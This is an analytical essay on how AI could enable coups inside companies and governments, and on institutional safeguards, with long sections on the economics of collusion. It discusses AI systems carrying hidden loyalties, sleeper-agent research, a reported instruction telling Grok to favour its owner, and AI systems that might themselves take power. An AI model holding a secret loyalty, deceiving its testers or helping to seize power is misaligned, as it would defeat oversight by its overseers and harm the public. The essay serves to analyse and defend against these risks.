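A secret loyalty would let someone control institutions they have no authority over. The head of an AI company can't give orders to an army, but might secretly control the AI systems the company sells to that army. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, one generation could also pass the loyalty to the next, and very few people would need to know. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. These experiments show that the idea is coherent, but they don't show that military AI systems could hide a loyalty for years.

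Exclusive access could arise in two ways. Rising costs or government mergers of projects may leave fewer leading developers, and the executives of those that remain may keep the strongest systems to themselves for security reasons. Forethought thinks that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept would do about a month's thinking each day. One person with sole use of such a workforce would have more help with planning than any government has now.

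These conditions reinforce each other. A chief executive whose researchers are all loyal AI systems has no human researcher nearby to object to planting a secret loyalty. Exclusive access leaves outsiders without tools good enough to detect it. Secretly loyal systems could then give their best work to one person and worse advice to everyone else. To see how much this matters, suppose each condition has a 20% chance of arising. If they are independent, all three arise less than 1% of the time. If the first raises the chance of the second to 50%, and the two together raise the chance of the third to 80%, all three arise 8% of the time. (These numbers are only illustrative, and a coup might need only one of the conditions.)

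### Systems that never leave the company

Outsiders can try out a model that a company has released, but they may not even know about one that only its developer uses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, is about this practice, called internal deployment. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company could give access to all its staff, only some teams, or only its leaders. In the most restrictive case, the chief executive would have access and the board would not.

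Stix and colleagues describe how replacing people with AI could concentrate power. A company uses its best system to speed up AI research, then uses the better system that results to speed it up further. Much of the improvement comes from software, so the company needn't build a data centre or buy chips that outsiders would notice. It may end up with an AI workforce that can outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry before regulators know it exists.

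They also give a rough calculation. Better algorithms currently reduce the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. If AI researchers cut that to a ninth, the company would make a year's normal progress in six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but research that was three times as fast would take only four months. Either way, a board that saw only released products would be judging the company by systems its staff had long since replaced.

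In another scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next model. They may not intend to seize anything. They could start with ordinary work, then ask for help with a political problem, and gradually come to use the model for their own purposes. An executive who did this with human staff would need intermediaries, who might object and would probably leave a paper trail.

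In one minor case, a company's AI system appeared to favour its owner. According to press reports that an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, xAI at one point instructed Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This was an ordinary written instruction that soon became public, so it is a poor example of a secret loyalty. It also doesn't show that Musk asked for the instruction, but it does show that someone at the company was able to add it.

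### How much of the work AI already does

AI could probably replace engineers at AI companies before the other people a leader depends on. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Amodei had predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, so progress has been fast but apparently slower than he expected.

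Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Both companies measured these results themselves and have an interest in appearing to be ahead.

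Even if the figures are accurate, neither company could dismiss all its researchers now, but staff could lose much of their power long before either company could do that. A company of 770 people that can't survive losing 500 of them has to take a mass walkout seriously. If AI let it run adequately with 150, its chief executive could let 600 leave and keep the most loyal.

Soldiers will probably be harder to replace than programmers, because fighting is physical. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once they are mass-produced, but they would need to improve a great deal before they could replace soldiers. A plotter wouldn't have to automate a whole army, though, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

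AI may also help plotters who still rely on people. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. That seems plausible, but disruption is much easier than taking power. Shutting down a country's payment system would not make its police obey the plotters.

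### Reasons it might not happen

A leader might not trust AI systems enough to depend on them. A dictator can learn a general's debts and ambitions, but nobody can yet inspect a complex AI system and be sure whom it is loyal to. A president who bought an automated army would have to worry that it secretly obeyed the head of the company that made it. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious, but thinks competition with a rival country could push them to deploy systems too early. Companies have fewer reasons to wait, since executives can largely run them as they like and automation saves money. Leaders' distrust could be useful, because a president who fears that AI systems are secretly loyal to someone else will want good tests for hidden loyalties, and those tests might also reveal systems that are secretly loyal to the president.

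Another objection is that AI systems this capable would take power for themselves. Forethought replies that a coup is possible whether or not developers learn to give AI the goals they intend. If developers succeed, they can make the AI serve one person. If they fail without noticing, a leader might seize power with the AI's help and then lose that power to it. An obviously disobedient system would probably deter plotters. This reply shows that reliably obedient AI would not solve the problem, but not whether people or AI systems are the greater danger. A board would probably see similar warning signs whether a leader or an AI was taking power, as AI systems gained access to more of the company and fewer people checked their work.

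Rival companies and governments would also have strong reasons to stop a coup. Forethought agrees that having several equally capable developers would make a coup less likely, but worries that the leader could pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated. The gap between the leader and a rival four months behind would then be as large as the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2. Davidson's estimate is weak support for Forethought's argument because it is his own. The speed of AI progress is another of his main subjects, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

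There is also evidence against a widening lead. Forethought notes that since 2020 more than twenty organisations have trained models among the most expensive, compared with four in the previous two decades, and that less wealthy developers can often match a leading model a year or two later. For now, governments have armies, courts and the power to arrest an executive. These would offer much less protection if the head of state were leading the coup, or if the army depended on the executive's systems.

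Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high", but supports this mostly with arguments and invented scenarios about systems that don't yet exist. The first premise has the best support, because companies are already automating their research for ordinary commercial reasons. Secret loyalty is the most speculative, because someone would have to plant the loyalty and hide it from everyone who tests the system.

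### AI systems that refuse

The most direct remedy is to train AI systems to refuse the orders that a decent official would refuse. Forethought recommends that they follow the law and decline to help anyone, including the developer's own executives, bypass the developer's security or insert a secret loyalty. They should also refuse to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. For example, an AI assistant to the council of seven could write the chair's speeches but would not help the chair hide a test result from the other six members.

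Such a system might be more likely than a person to refuse a leader's orders, because it has no livelihood or family for the leader to threaten. But a thousand copies of one model, unlike a thousand soldiers, share the same weaknesses, so an argument that persuades one copy to obey will probably persuade the rest. As with copies that advise a council, using models from different developers would help.

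It is also hard to decide how an AI system should interpret an unclear rule. If the system follows the intentions of the people who wrote the rule, they gain too much power. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. Forethought doesn't settle this, and mainly recommends testing systems on an enormous number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

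Suppose a board dismisses its chief executive, who claims the vote was invalid and orders the company's AI systems to ignore it. If the vote was valid, systems that followed the company's rules would obey the board. They might uphold the dismissal more reliably than human staff, who may prefer the old leader. But they would offer no protection when the rules themselves favour the leader. At SpaceX, they would presumably treat any dismissal of Musk without his consent as invalid.

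A leader who controls how a company trains its models could remove this safeguard fairly easily by ordering a version that never refuses. Developers already make such "helpful-only" models for research. Forethought suggests recording all use of them, requiring several people to approve access, or not making them at all. The last option would be safest, but it would make some safety research harder, because researchers use these models to find out what a system could do without its restrictions.

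### Published rules of behaviour

Some developers publish a model specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. If a company publishes the whole document, customers and employees can see whether it gives the chief executive special treatment. A leader can change the document, but the change will be public and somebody may ask about it.

Publishing the document doesn't prove that a model follows it. Developers would also need to publish test results and let others check them. A leader could keep parts of the document secret for security reasons, some of them sound. Forethought suggests publishing a redacted version and showing the full text to several outside parties.

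Rules in a contract are harder to remove. If a government buys an AI system on terms that forbid using it for party politics, the president can't change those terms without the company's agreement. But a government that is the company's biggest customer could put a lot of pressure on it to agree.

### Checks for hidden loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty might follow its published rules whenever anyone was watching. Forethought therefore recommends alignment audits, which check models for hidden aims. Independent auditors would need to examine the model, its training data and its training code. The developer could also divide the training work among several human teams so that no one person controlled all of it. It could record a digital fingerprint of the finished model to reveal any later tampering.

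These audits depend on methods that researchers are still developing. A clean result would be reassuring only if the auditors had shown that they could find hidden aims in other models. An auditor may also be much less capable than the developer, especially if everyone with the right expertise works at the only leading project.

A chief executive could cancel a voluntary audit, choose a lenient auditor or delay the auditor's access to files. Requiring an audit by law or in a sales contract would make this harder. The board could also discourage the chief executive from refusing an audit by making a release depend on it.

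### Sharing access

If several groups can use the strongest systems, one leader can't easily gain a large advantage from them. Forethought recommends giving the board, many employees, auditors and legislators from different parties the same access to strategic advice as the company's executives. Members of the council of seven could then ask the chair's own AI system to find weaknesses in the chair's proposal.

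Some abilities are too dangerous to share so widely. A model that can design weapons should have several official overseers but few users. A model that is good at hacking should go first to the people who protect important computer systems, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. These restrictions protect the public from criminals and foreign spies, but they bring back some of the danger of exclusive access. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, it reduced the risk from criminals and spies but may have slightly increased the risk from exclusive access.

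Of these safeguards, shared access is probably the one a leader could remove with the least suspicion, because there will nearly always be a real security reason to take a dangerous model away from another twenty people. The people losing access are likely to notice, though, and have some power to resist. A company could require the board's approval before executives keep any system that board members can't use.

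### Buying military systems from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't control all of them. The suppliers must also use AI from different developers, because robots from three manufacturers could share the same secret loyalty if they all run on one company's model.

This proposal is in some tension with the report's observation that a few battalions can be enough for a coup. If three suppliers each provided a third of a large automated army, any one supplier's share would be far larger than a few battalions. The proposal works only if the other two-thirds can respond quickly and somebody they obey wants them to.

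Having several suppliers also doesn't help if every system obeys the same president. Forethought therefore proposes dividing command, either by giving each officer a small group of machines or by requiring several officials to approve large operations. It more tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. A president might try to suspend that rule in an emergency, but the purpose would be obvious to everyone. Replacing the suppliers would be slower than suspending the rule and harder to hide, because the army would have to rebuild its equipment.

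### What a leader can't remove alone

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. Some safeguards can't be changed without another party's consent. Influential people would lose something if other safeguards disappeared. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would never spend years preparing. A safeguard that a determined plotter could defeat might still stop most of these opportunists.

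The report's most hopeful argument is that powerful people should support these protections now, because none of them knows who will be able to stage a coup. That argument was probably more persuasive in April 2025 than it will be later. As AI companies pull ahead or fall behind, their leaders will know better whether the rules would restrain them or their rivals, and those in front will have less reason to support the rules.

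Keeping people in important jobs is a simpler safeguard. Forethought says that employees should keep some influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, and that different human teams should control different stages of it. This would make research slower and more expensive. A chief executive could also weaken the safeguard gradually by not replacing people who leave and citing the savings each time. To guard against this, a board could set a minimum number of people who must approve each stage, and treat a reduction in that number as seriously as a change to its own voting rules.

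The board can also test the safeguards. Forethought recommends that a designated team try, under realistic conditions, to gain access to an unrestricted model and to insert a secret loyalty into a model. Since the main concern is senior insiders, the team should start with the chief executive's permissions and report its findings to the board.

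## Collusion among the leaders

A board can require several people to approve each stage of an AI system's development, but this protects the company only if each person decides independently. If they have secretly agreed to back each other, their approvals reflect a single judgement.

Collusion is harder to notice than domination because the colluders follow the rules. If three members of a seven-member council secretly promise their votes to the chair, the chair wins four to three, and the minutes show an ordinary majority.

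### Agreements that aren't collusion

Committee members often agree with each other, usually without harm. Three council members might form an open coalition by announcing that they will vote together against any release that lacks an outside audit. The other four know about the coalition and can argue against its position or offer an audit to win the three votes.

Members can honestly agree without arranging it beforehand. If a model fails its tests badly and all seven members read the results separately, they will probably all vote to refuse.

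In groupthink, people keep quiet about their doubts because they want to fit in. Two council members might each worry about a test result, notice that nobody else has mentioned it, and vote for the release without having promised anyone anything. If the council had asked for written opinions before the meeting, both might have admitted their doubts, whereas a colluding member would have written something misleading.

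Capture by outsiders happens when someone outside the council gains influence over a member. For example, a chip supplier might hint to one member that it has well-paid jobs for people who understand its business. That member has no deal with the other six, so this isn't collusion among the leaders. It would become collusion if the supplier also gained influence over a second member and the two coordinated their votes.

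The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 are harder to classify. They agreed on the dismissal privately and hid the plan from him, but this seems better described as confidential preparation than as collusion. The company's rules entitled them to decide this together, they announced the decision at once, and nobody has shown that any of them traded a vote for a favour. Any board that expected its chief executive to resist would do the same, and a board that could never meet without its chief executive would find it very hard to dismiss one.

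There is no publicly documented case of collusion, in this sense, among the leaders of an AI developer. Any four of Anthropic's founders can direct the founders' special share, but they are an open coalition because the company's prospectus describes the arrangement. The lack of a known case isn't very reassuring, since colluders hide what they do and outsiders see little of how these companies make decisions. Without a known case, the evidence has to come from economic theory, other institutions and laboratory experiments.

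### The price of an inspector's silence

The standard economic model of collusion comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal version 1986), which describes an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a principal benefits from it, and a supervisor watches the agent because the principal can't. Tirole's examples include a manager who supervises workers for shareholders and a PhD adviser who supervises a student for the economics profession. At an AI developer, the principal might be the board, the supervisor the head of safety testing, and the agent an executive who wants to release a model.

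In Tirole's main example, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the principal. If the principal could see every payment between the engineer and the worker, it could get honest reports cheaply. It could pay the engineer a fixed salary, which would give the engineer no reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay for each fault.

This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. A worker who loses money for every reported fault will offer the engineer part of that money to overlook it, and an engineer on a fixed salary has no financial reason to refuse. In Tirole's simplest case, the principal can't get the truth however much it pays, so hiring an engineer brings no benefit.

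That case is extreme because the principal has no other sign of quality. If customers later return the faulty pieces, the principal can reduce the engineer's pay for missing them. A council could similarly hold back part of an inspector's pay until a model has been in use for two years, although this would do little to make up for a catastrophe the model caused in the meantime.

The principal can also pay the inspector for bad news. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, studied a regulatory agency that inspects a company on behalf of the US Congress, and their assumptions show how large the payment must be:

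1. The agent gains an amount Δ if the supervisor hides a finding.
2. Secret payments are wasteful. For the supervisor to receive $1, the agent must spend $(1 + λ), where λ measures the cost of hiding the payment. This includes the risk of prosecution, any guilt the supervisor feels, and the fact that a lavish dinner is worth less to the supervisor than its price in cash.
3. The agent won't spend more than Δ, so the supervisor can receive at most Δ/(1 + λ).
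4. The supervisor will therefore report the finding if the reward for doing so, s, is at least as large: s ≥ Δ/(1 + λ).

Suppose an executive will gain 100 if an inspector hides a dangerous test result, and hiding the payment wastes half of what the executive spends (so λ = 1). The inspector can then receive at most 50. If the board offers a reward of only 40, the executive can spend 90 on a bribe worth 45 to the inspector. The inspector ends up 5 better off than with the reward, and the executive keeps 10. If the board offers 50, the executive would have to spend the entire gain to match it, and so has no reason to offer a bribe.

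The board pays the reward only when the inspector finds something. If that happens in one review out of ten, the reward costs an average of 5 per review. The board could also make bribes harder to hide. If hiding them wasted three-quarters of the money, a reward of 25 would be enough. Or the board could reduce what the executive stands to gain, for example by not tying bonuses to launch dates. Laffont and Tirole's main conclusion is that organisations will respond to the danger of capture by reducing such gains.

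This is hard to apply to AI. Laffont and Tirole assume that the inspector can hide evidence but can't invent it. Safety tests are often ambiguous, so an inspector who earns 50 for bad news might exaggerate. The board could wait to pay until another team had reproduced the result. The reward may also be absurdly large. If a release would raise the value of an executive's shares by $1 billion, the same formula could justify paying the inspector $500 million. A board that wouldn't pay this much has to rely more on the inspector's conscience and the threat of prison.

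The model also depends on an honest principal. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, and admit that this is an oversimplification. On the council, the colluders might set the inspector's pay themselves, in which case someone else, such as a foundation or a regulator, would have to offer the reward.

### Favours instead of cash

Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are possible but uncommon. An official is more likely to hope for a job in the industry, or to be lenient with people there who have become friends. A company can also reward an agency by not criticising it in public. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who warned that military officers who were too strict with contractors might damage their chances of a second career.

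This can happen without an explicit promise if an inspector notices where previous inspectors now work. AI safety testing is a small field with few large employers, so an inspector who annoys one of them may lose access to a good share of the available jobs.

Tirole found some evidence of hidden favours in the work of the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting office and France's state tobacco monopoly. Managers there struggled to learn from foremen what went on in the workshops, because the foremen usually sided with the employees. The foremen needed no bribes to do this, since they had to get on with the same people every day. We can't judge how common the problem is from two French organisations studied more than sixty years ago, but many people who have worked in an office will recognise it.

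Tirole concluded that long relationships make secret agreements easier to keep, because people can return favours later. He thought this helped explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. The risk of collusion may also explain why they rely on rigid rules. An inspector who decides whether a model is "too dangerous" can sell a favourable judgement. The inspector has less to sell if a rule forbids release whenever the model completes more than two of a hundred specified attacks, though someone still has to run the tests honestly.

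### Paying the inspector not to look

An executive can collude with the head of safety testing before a test produces a bad result. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include payments that the agent makes before any inspection so that the supervisor stops monitoring. This may be safer for both of them, because if the head of safety testing never orders an expensive test, there is no result to hide and no false report for anybody to discover.

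Suppose a test takes effort worth 5 to the inspector and has a 20% chance of revealing the problem. With a reward of 50 for a finding, the inspector expects to gain 10 from the test, or 5 after subtracting the effort. The executive expects to lose 20 (a 20% chance of losing 100) and can therefore give the inspector up to 10 for not looking. That is more than 5, so they can make a deal, even though the same reward was large enough to prevent a bribe after a finding. The board would have to raise the reward to 75 to prevent this deal.

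If the test cost only 1 and had a 50% chance of finding the problem, a reward of 52 would be enough. Bac and Kucuksenel similarly conclude that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Many of the most important tests of AI systems are neither cheap nor likely to produce information. A company could deal with this by deciding in advance which tests it will run, so that the inspector has to explain any that are missing.

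### Two inspectors instead of one

A bribe is harder to arrange if it has to silence several people. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and Martimort analysed a government that divides supervision of a company among several regulators it cannot trust. They found that the division can limit each regulator's freedom to make secret deals and make collusion easier to prevent.

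A simpler example than theirs shows why this might work. Suppose two inspectors discover the dangerous result, and the board promises 30 to whichever of them reports it first. The executive must give each inspector at least 30 to keep quiet. Because half the money is wasted, this costs 120, more than the executive's gain of 100. With a single inspector, the board had to offer 50.

But the division fails in several circumstances. If only one inspector has found the problem, and the executive knows which one, the executive can offer that inspector up to 50, which is more than the reward of 30. If the inspectors trust each other, they can negotiate together, giving up a single reward of 30 to share a bribe of up to 50. Having two inspectors also achieves little if the chair appoints both. And if each inspector sees only half the evidence, neither may realise that the model is dangerous.

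Laffont and Martimort's result applies only when the regulators make secret offers that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances, so it doesn't cover every bargain an executive might propose.

Capture can harm a council even when opposing interests capture different members. Laffont and Tirole found that such pressures can add to each other instead of cancelling out. In their model, each interest group pays the agency to hide the facts that the group dislikes. On a council, a supplier that wants a quick release might control one member, while a competitor that wants a delay controls another. The first member would hide evidence of danger, the second would hide evidence of safety, and the other five members would know less about both.

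### Which ruling groups last

Members who collude against their colleagues also have to worry about each other, as Stalin's colleagues did in the model of expulsions described earlier, where nobody can make a binding promise. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) finds that without binding promises, ruling groups of three can be stable but groups of two almost never are, and predicts that three-person juntas will be more common than two-person ones.

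The same reasoning can be applied to seven members with nearly, but not exactly, equal power:

1. Two members aren't safe together, because the slightly stronger one can expel the other.
2. Three are safe, as in the earlier example, because the weaker of any two plotters would be the next to go.
3. Four are not safe, because three of them can expel the fourth and then form a stable group.
4. Five and six are unsafe for the same reason. Among six, the strongest three slightly outweigh the other three.
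5. Seven are safe. To expel anyone, the plotters need at least four members. But a ruling group of four, five or six would soon shrink to three. Anyone who expects to be left out of the final three refuses to join, and three members aren't strong enough to overpower the other four.

A breakaway group of four therefore fails because its weakest member can see what will happen next. This also means a vacancy on a council of seven is more dangerous than it looks, because it leaves six members.

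This result is fragile. If all seven had exactly equal power, two members would be safe together because neither could expel the other. Three would then be unsafe, four would be safe, and a breakaway four could succeed against the council. The result also depends on the plotters being able to predict which of them would be expelled later. If each of the four plotters had an equal chance of being in the final three, joining would give them a 75% chance of a third of the power. Their average share would be 25%, compared with the 14% they have as one of seven. They might well take the gamble, unless they expected expulsion to bring something worse than the loss of their seats.

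The assumption about promises matters most here, because a secret agreement is an attempt to get around it. If four members each hold damaging evidence about the others, they can't safely expel one another, and their group could last for years. Colluders therefore have a reason to involve each other in something shameful early.

### From a secret majority to one ruler

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a group of three can go on ruling together, so collusion doesn't have to end in domination. It does when one colluder gains more from the arrangement than the others.

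On the council, the chair is well placed to do this. Suppose the chair makes a separate deal with each of three members, and each member knows only about their own. The four then use their majority to fill the next two vacancies among the other seats with people who owe their careers to the chair. The chair now needs only one of the three allies to win a vote, and can stop doing favours for the other two, who can't threaten to expose the arrangement without exposing themselves. If the new majority also raises the number of votes needed to dismiss the chair, even an open rebellion by all the remaining members may fail.

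Something like this happened in the Soviet leadership. In 1924 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had seven members. In his autobiography, *My Life* (1930), Leon Trotsky described how the other six met secretly with Valerian Kuibyshev before Politburo meetings to settle questions without him. Kuibyshev ran the commission that was supposed to police the party, so the group included both a majority of the Politburo and an official responsible for oversight. Trotsky was not a neutral witness, but Grigory Zinoviev, one of the six, later confirmed that the group existed.

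The group split after isolating Trotsky. Stalin sided with Nikolai Bukharin and others against Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, then turned on Bukharin and his allies. By the end of 1930 Stalin was the only one of the seven still in the Politburo. Each of these majorities had helped to remove a rival who might later have helped its members resist Stalin.

A ruler who has risen like this also has reason to fear capable colleagues. In their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), Egorov and Sonin list palace coups and the breakdown of the ruler's own coalition among the main threats to dictators, and use such threats to explain why dictators hire loyalists for jobs that require competence. An AI developer's chair might likewise prefer a loyal but less capable head of safety testing. The council would then be much less able to detect honest mistakes as well as dishonesty.

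### Traitors among the generals

Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which some members of a group lie to stop the others from coordinating. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, describes it using generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, but some generals may be traitors who send different messages to different people. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if the total number of generals is more than three times the number of traitors. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two traitors, but a group needs ten members to tolerate three.

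In the smallest case, a chair tells two colleagues, Ana and Ben, whether to halt an AI system. The chair tells Ana to halt it, but Ben says the chair told him to continue. Ana can't tell whether the chair gave them different orders or Ben is lying, because she would receive the same messages either way. If there is a third colleague and only one of the four people is a traitor, the colleagues can compare what they heard and follow the majority.

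Two colluders can easily swing a close vote on a human council of seven. The result from Lamport, Shostak and Pease doesn't rule this out, because it concerns whether the loyal members act together, not whether they decide wisely. The one-third limit also doesn't carry over well to a council, whose members can sign documents and meet in one room. With signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, because a traitor can no longer misreport what someone else said.

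A liar benefits from private conversations. A chair might tell three members that the lawyers have approved a release, and tell the other three that the safety team has. If the chair had to make both claims in writing to all six, one of them could check with the lawyers and the safety team.

### Experiments with bribes, cartels and dice

Researchers can't easily observe secret deals between executives, but they can watch students make them for small amounts of money.

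Klaus Abbink tested a common anti-corruption measure in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). One student played a company and could offer money to another, who played an official. The official could then make a decision that helped the company but cost the other participants money. In one version the same two students played together for thirty rounds, while in another each company faced a randomly chosen official every round. Rotation reduced the average bribe by almost half and the harmful decisions that resulted from bribery by about two-thirds. This fits Tirole's view that secret agreements depend on long relationships, because an official who takes money from a stranger has little reason to return the favour.

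*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), by Maria Bigoni and her co-authors, describes an experiment on cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Pairs of students set prices as competing firms and could discuss them first, at the risk of a fine. The researchers compared different rules for students who reported their cartel. When informers had to pay the fine too, fewer cartels formed, but those cartels charged higher prices. The students used reporting as a punishment, accepting a fine themselves to hurt a partner who had undercut them.

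When the first student to report escaped the fine, even fewer cartels formed, though the surviving cartels were more stable. When informers also received a reward, prices fell to the competitive level. Immunity and rewards seem to work partly by making people afraid to enter an agreement, so a council that adopted them might benefit even if it never received a report.

In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi studied how people come to cheat together. One person rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second person saw the report, then privately rolled another die and reported that number. If the reports matched, each person received that many euros, so two sixes earned them €6 each. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time. The actual pairs reported a match about 82% of the time, and matches were 48% more common than when one person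 rolled and reported both numbers alone.

The pairs could not discuss a plan, but the first person could report a six and the second could choose to match it. Matches became less common when the researchers changed the payments so that the two people no longer gained equally, and it made little difference whose payment they changed. A company might therefore weaken collusion by changing only one person's incentives, for example by making sure that its head of safety testing owns no shares that would rise in value after a release.

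The effects found in these experiments could be larger or smaller among the leaders of an AI company. The students played for a few euros, mostly with strangers, and would never need the other person's help again. Executives may have worked together for a decade, which should make collusion easier, but they also have reputations to lose and may face prosecution. The differences between versions of each experiment are more informative than the totals. Rotation plausibly makes bribery harder in general, but there is no good reason to expect it to prevent two-thirds of harmful decisions on a real council. Abbink also changed the partners every round, while a council could hardly replace its members before every vote.

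### What a council could do

Each safeguard works against a particular way of making or keeping a secret agreement.

| What holds the agreement together | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The members owe their seats to the same person | Different bodies appoint different members |
| The members can repay favours over many years | Rotation of members and inspectors |
| Nobody can see how or why each member voted | Recorded votes, with written reasons |
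| Each member would suffer if the agreement came out | Immunity and a reward for the first to report it |

A private deal is harder to start when different bodies appoint the members, because the members don't all owe their seats to the same patron. If a foundation, the staff and an outside scientific body each chose two of the six ordinary members, the chair would have to win over members chosen by at least two of them to get four votes. The appointing bodies could still bargain with each other, but more people would then have to keep the secret.

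Rotation would reduce collusion among members, but it would also make them depend more on the chair if the chair doesn't rotate too. Members who leave every three years take their knowledge with them, and the chair and the chair's staff may soon be the only people who remember why the council made its earlier decisions. A council should therefore limit the chair's term as well, and stagger the other members' terms so that a few experienced people are always present.

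Recorded votes create a different problem. They let outsiders notice that someone always votes with the chair, and written reasons give investigators something to compare with the evidence. But they also let the chair check that a member who sold a vote has delivered it. Secret ballots made vote-buying harder in public elections for exactly this reason. The council could record its votes on releases, where the public has most need of an explanation, and vote secretly on whether to dismiss the chair, where members have most to fear from retaliation. (If the vote against dismissal is unanimous, everybody knows how everybody voted, but in that case the chair has nobody to punish.)

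Immunity for the first person to report works by making colluders suspicious of each other. Suppose a colluding member gains 50 if the secret lasts, loses 100 if someone else reveals it, and gains and loses nothing by reporting first with immunity. The member should report if the chance that someone else will report is more than one in three. If the council adds a reward of 20, that threshold falls to one in five. With a reward above 50, the member should report even if the others are certain to stay quiet.

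Informers must report to someone outside the agreement who can protect them, and this depends partly on whistleblower law. Large rewards may also attract false accusations, so the council could require evidence, such as messages or payment records, before paying. It should probably deny immunity to whoever organised the agreement. Otherwise, a chair could recruit three members and then earn a reward for exposing them.

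### When checks make officials cheaper to buy

Adding more checks carries a risk, because they can make a leader cheaper to bribe. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik, 2013) offers this as an explanation for why voters in several countries, including Venezuela and Ecuador, supported constitutions that gave their presidents more power. Checks and balances help voters by limiting how much public money a president can take for himself. But a president who gets little from office values a bribe more than one who is already rich, so a wealthy elite can buy favourable policies from him at a lower price. If the elite is well organised and the law against bribery is weak, poor voters may prefer an unchecked president who takes more for himself but is too expensive for the elite to bribe.

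The argument applies only where bribery is a realistic danger; elsewhere, voters lose by removing the checks. Even where it applies, an unchecked president whom nobody can afford to bribe can still do terrible things on his own initiative.

The argument implies that the council of seven should not be filled with members who get very little from their seats. Suppose an AI developer pays each of its outside members a small fee for a few meetings a year, and the chair usually ignores their advice. A supplier's offer of a consulting job might be worth many times what the seat is worth to them. Paying members well and giving them real influence would make them more expensive to bribe, but also more anxious to please anyone who can reappoint them. A single long, non-renewable term would reduce that anxiety, though members would start to think about their next job as the term ran out.

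## Authority split among too many

Most safeguards against a dominant leader or a secret deal bring in more people. A board adds a second inspector, lets outsiders choose some of its members, or gives a foundation the right to halt a release. But an organisation that keeps adding people who must agree will eventually struggle to do anything. If it instead gives more and more people the right to act alone, one of them will eventually do something that everyone else would have stopped.

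Both are fragmentation, but they need opposite repairs: fewer vetoes where nobody can act, and more where anybody can.

### When everyone must agree

Suppose ten people must all consent to an urgent, plainly needed repair, and each independently approves such measures 90% of the time. The chance that all ten approve is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the repair fails almost two times in three. For the group to pass 90% of needed measures, each member would have to approve about 99% of them.

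The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that the distance between veto players' views matters as well as how many there are. Veto players, also called veto holders, are people or bodies whose consent is necessary to change the status quo. Suppose safety rules are rated from 0 (none) to 100 (very strict), the present rules are at 60, and each veto holder accepts any change that brings the rules closer to their own ideal. Three holders who want 70, 80 and 90 can agree on anything between 60 and 80. A fourth who wants 75 makes no difference, because they accept everything the other three can agree on. A fourth who wants 62 will accept nothing above 64, and a fourth who wants 55 blocks every increase.

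This is awkward for a council, which needs members who think differently so that it can catch mistakes. It can get most of the benefit by giving unusual members a seat, a vote and full access to the evidence, but no individual veto.

Veto holders may also block a measure they like in order to get something for their consent. The legal scholar Michael Heller described the result in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). He wanted to explain why many Moscow shops stood empty in the early 1990s while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different agencies and owners held the rights to sell, lease and occupy the same shop, and each could keep a tenant out. Heller called this an anticommons, a resource that so many people can stop others from using that hardly anyone uses it. (In a commons, everybody can use the resource, and together they may use it up.)

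For example, a repair might be worth 100 to an organisation while each of ten veto holders demands 15 for agreeing to it. Their demands total 150, so the repair doesn't happen, though all ten would have gained if each had asked for 5. At an AI developer, a veto holder might demand computing power for a favourite project in return for agreeing.

### The Polish veto

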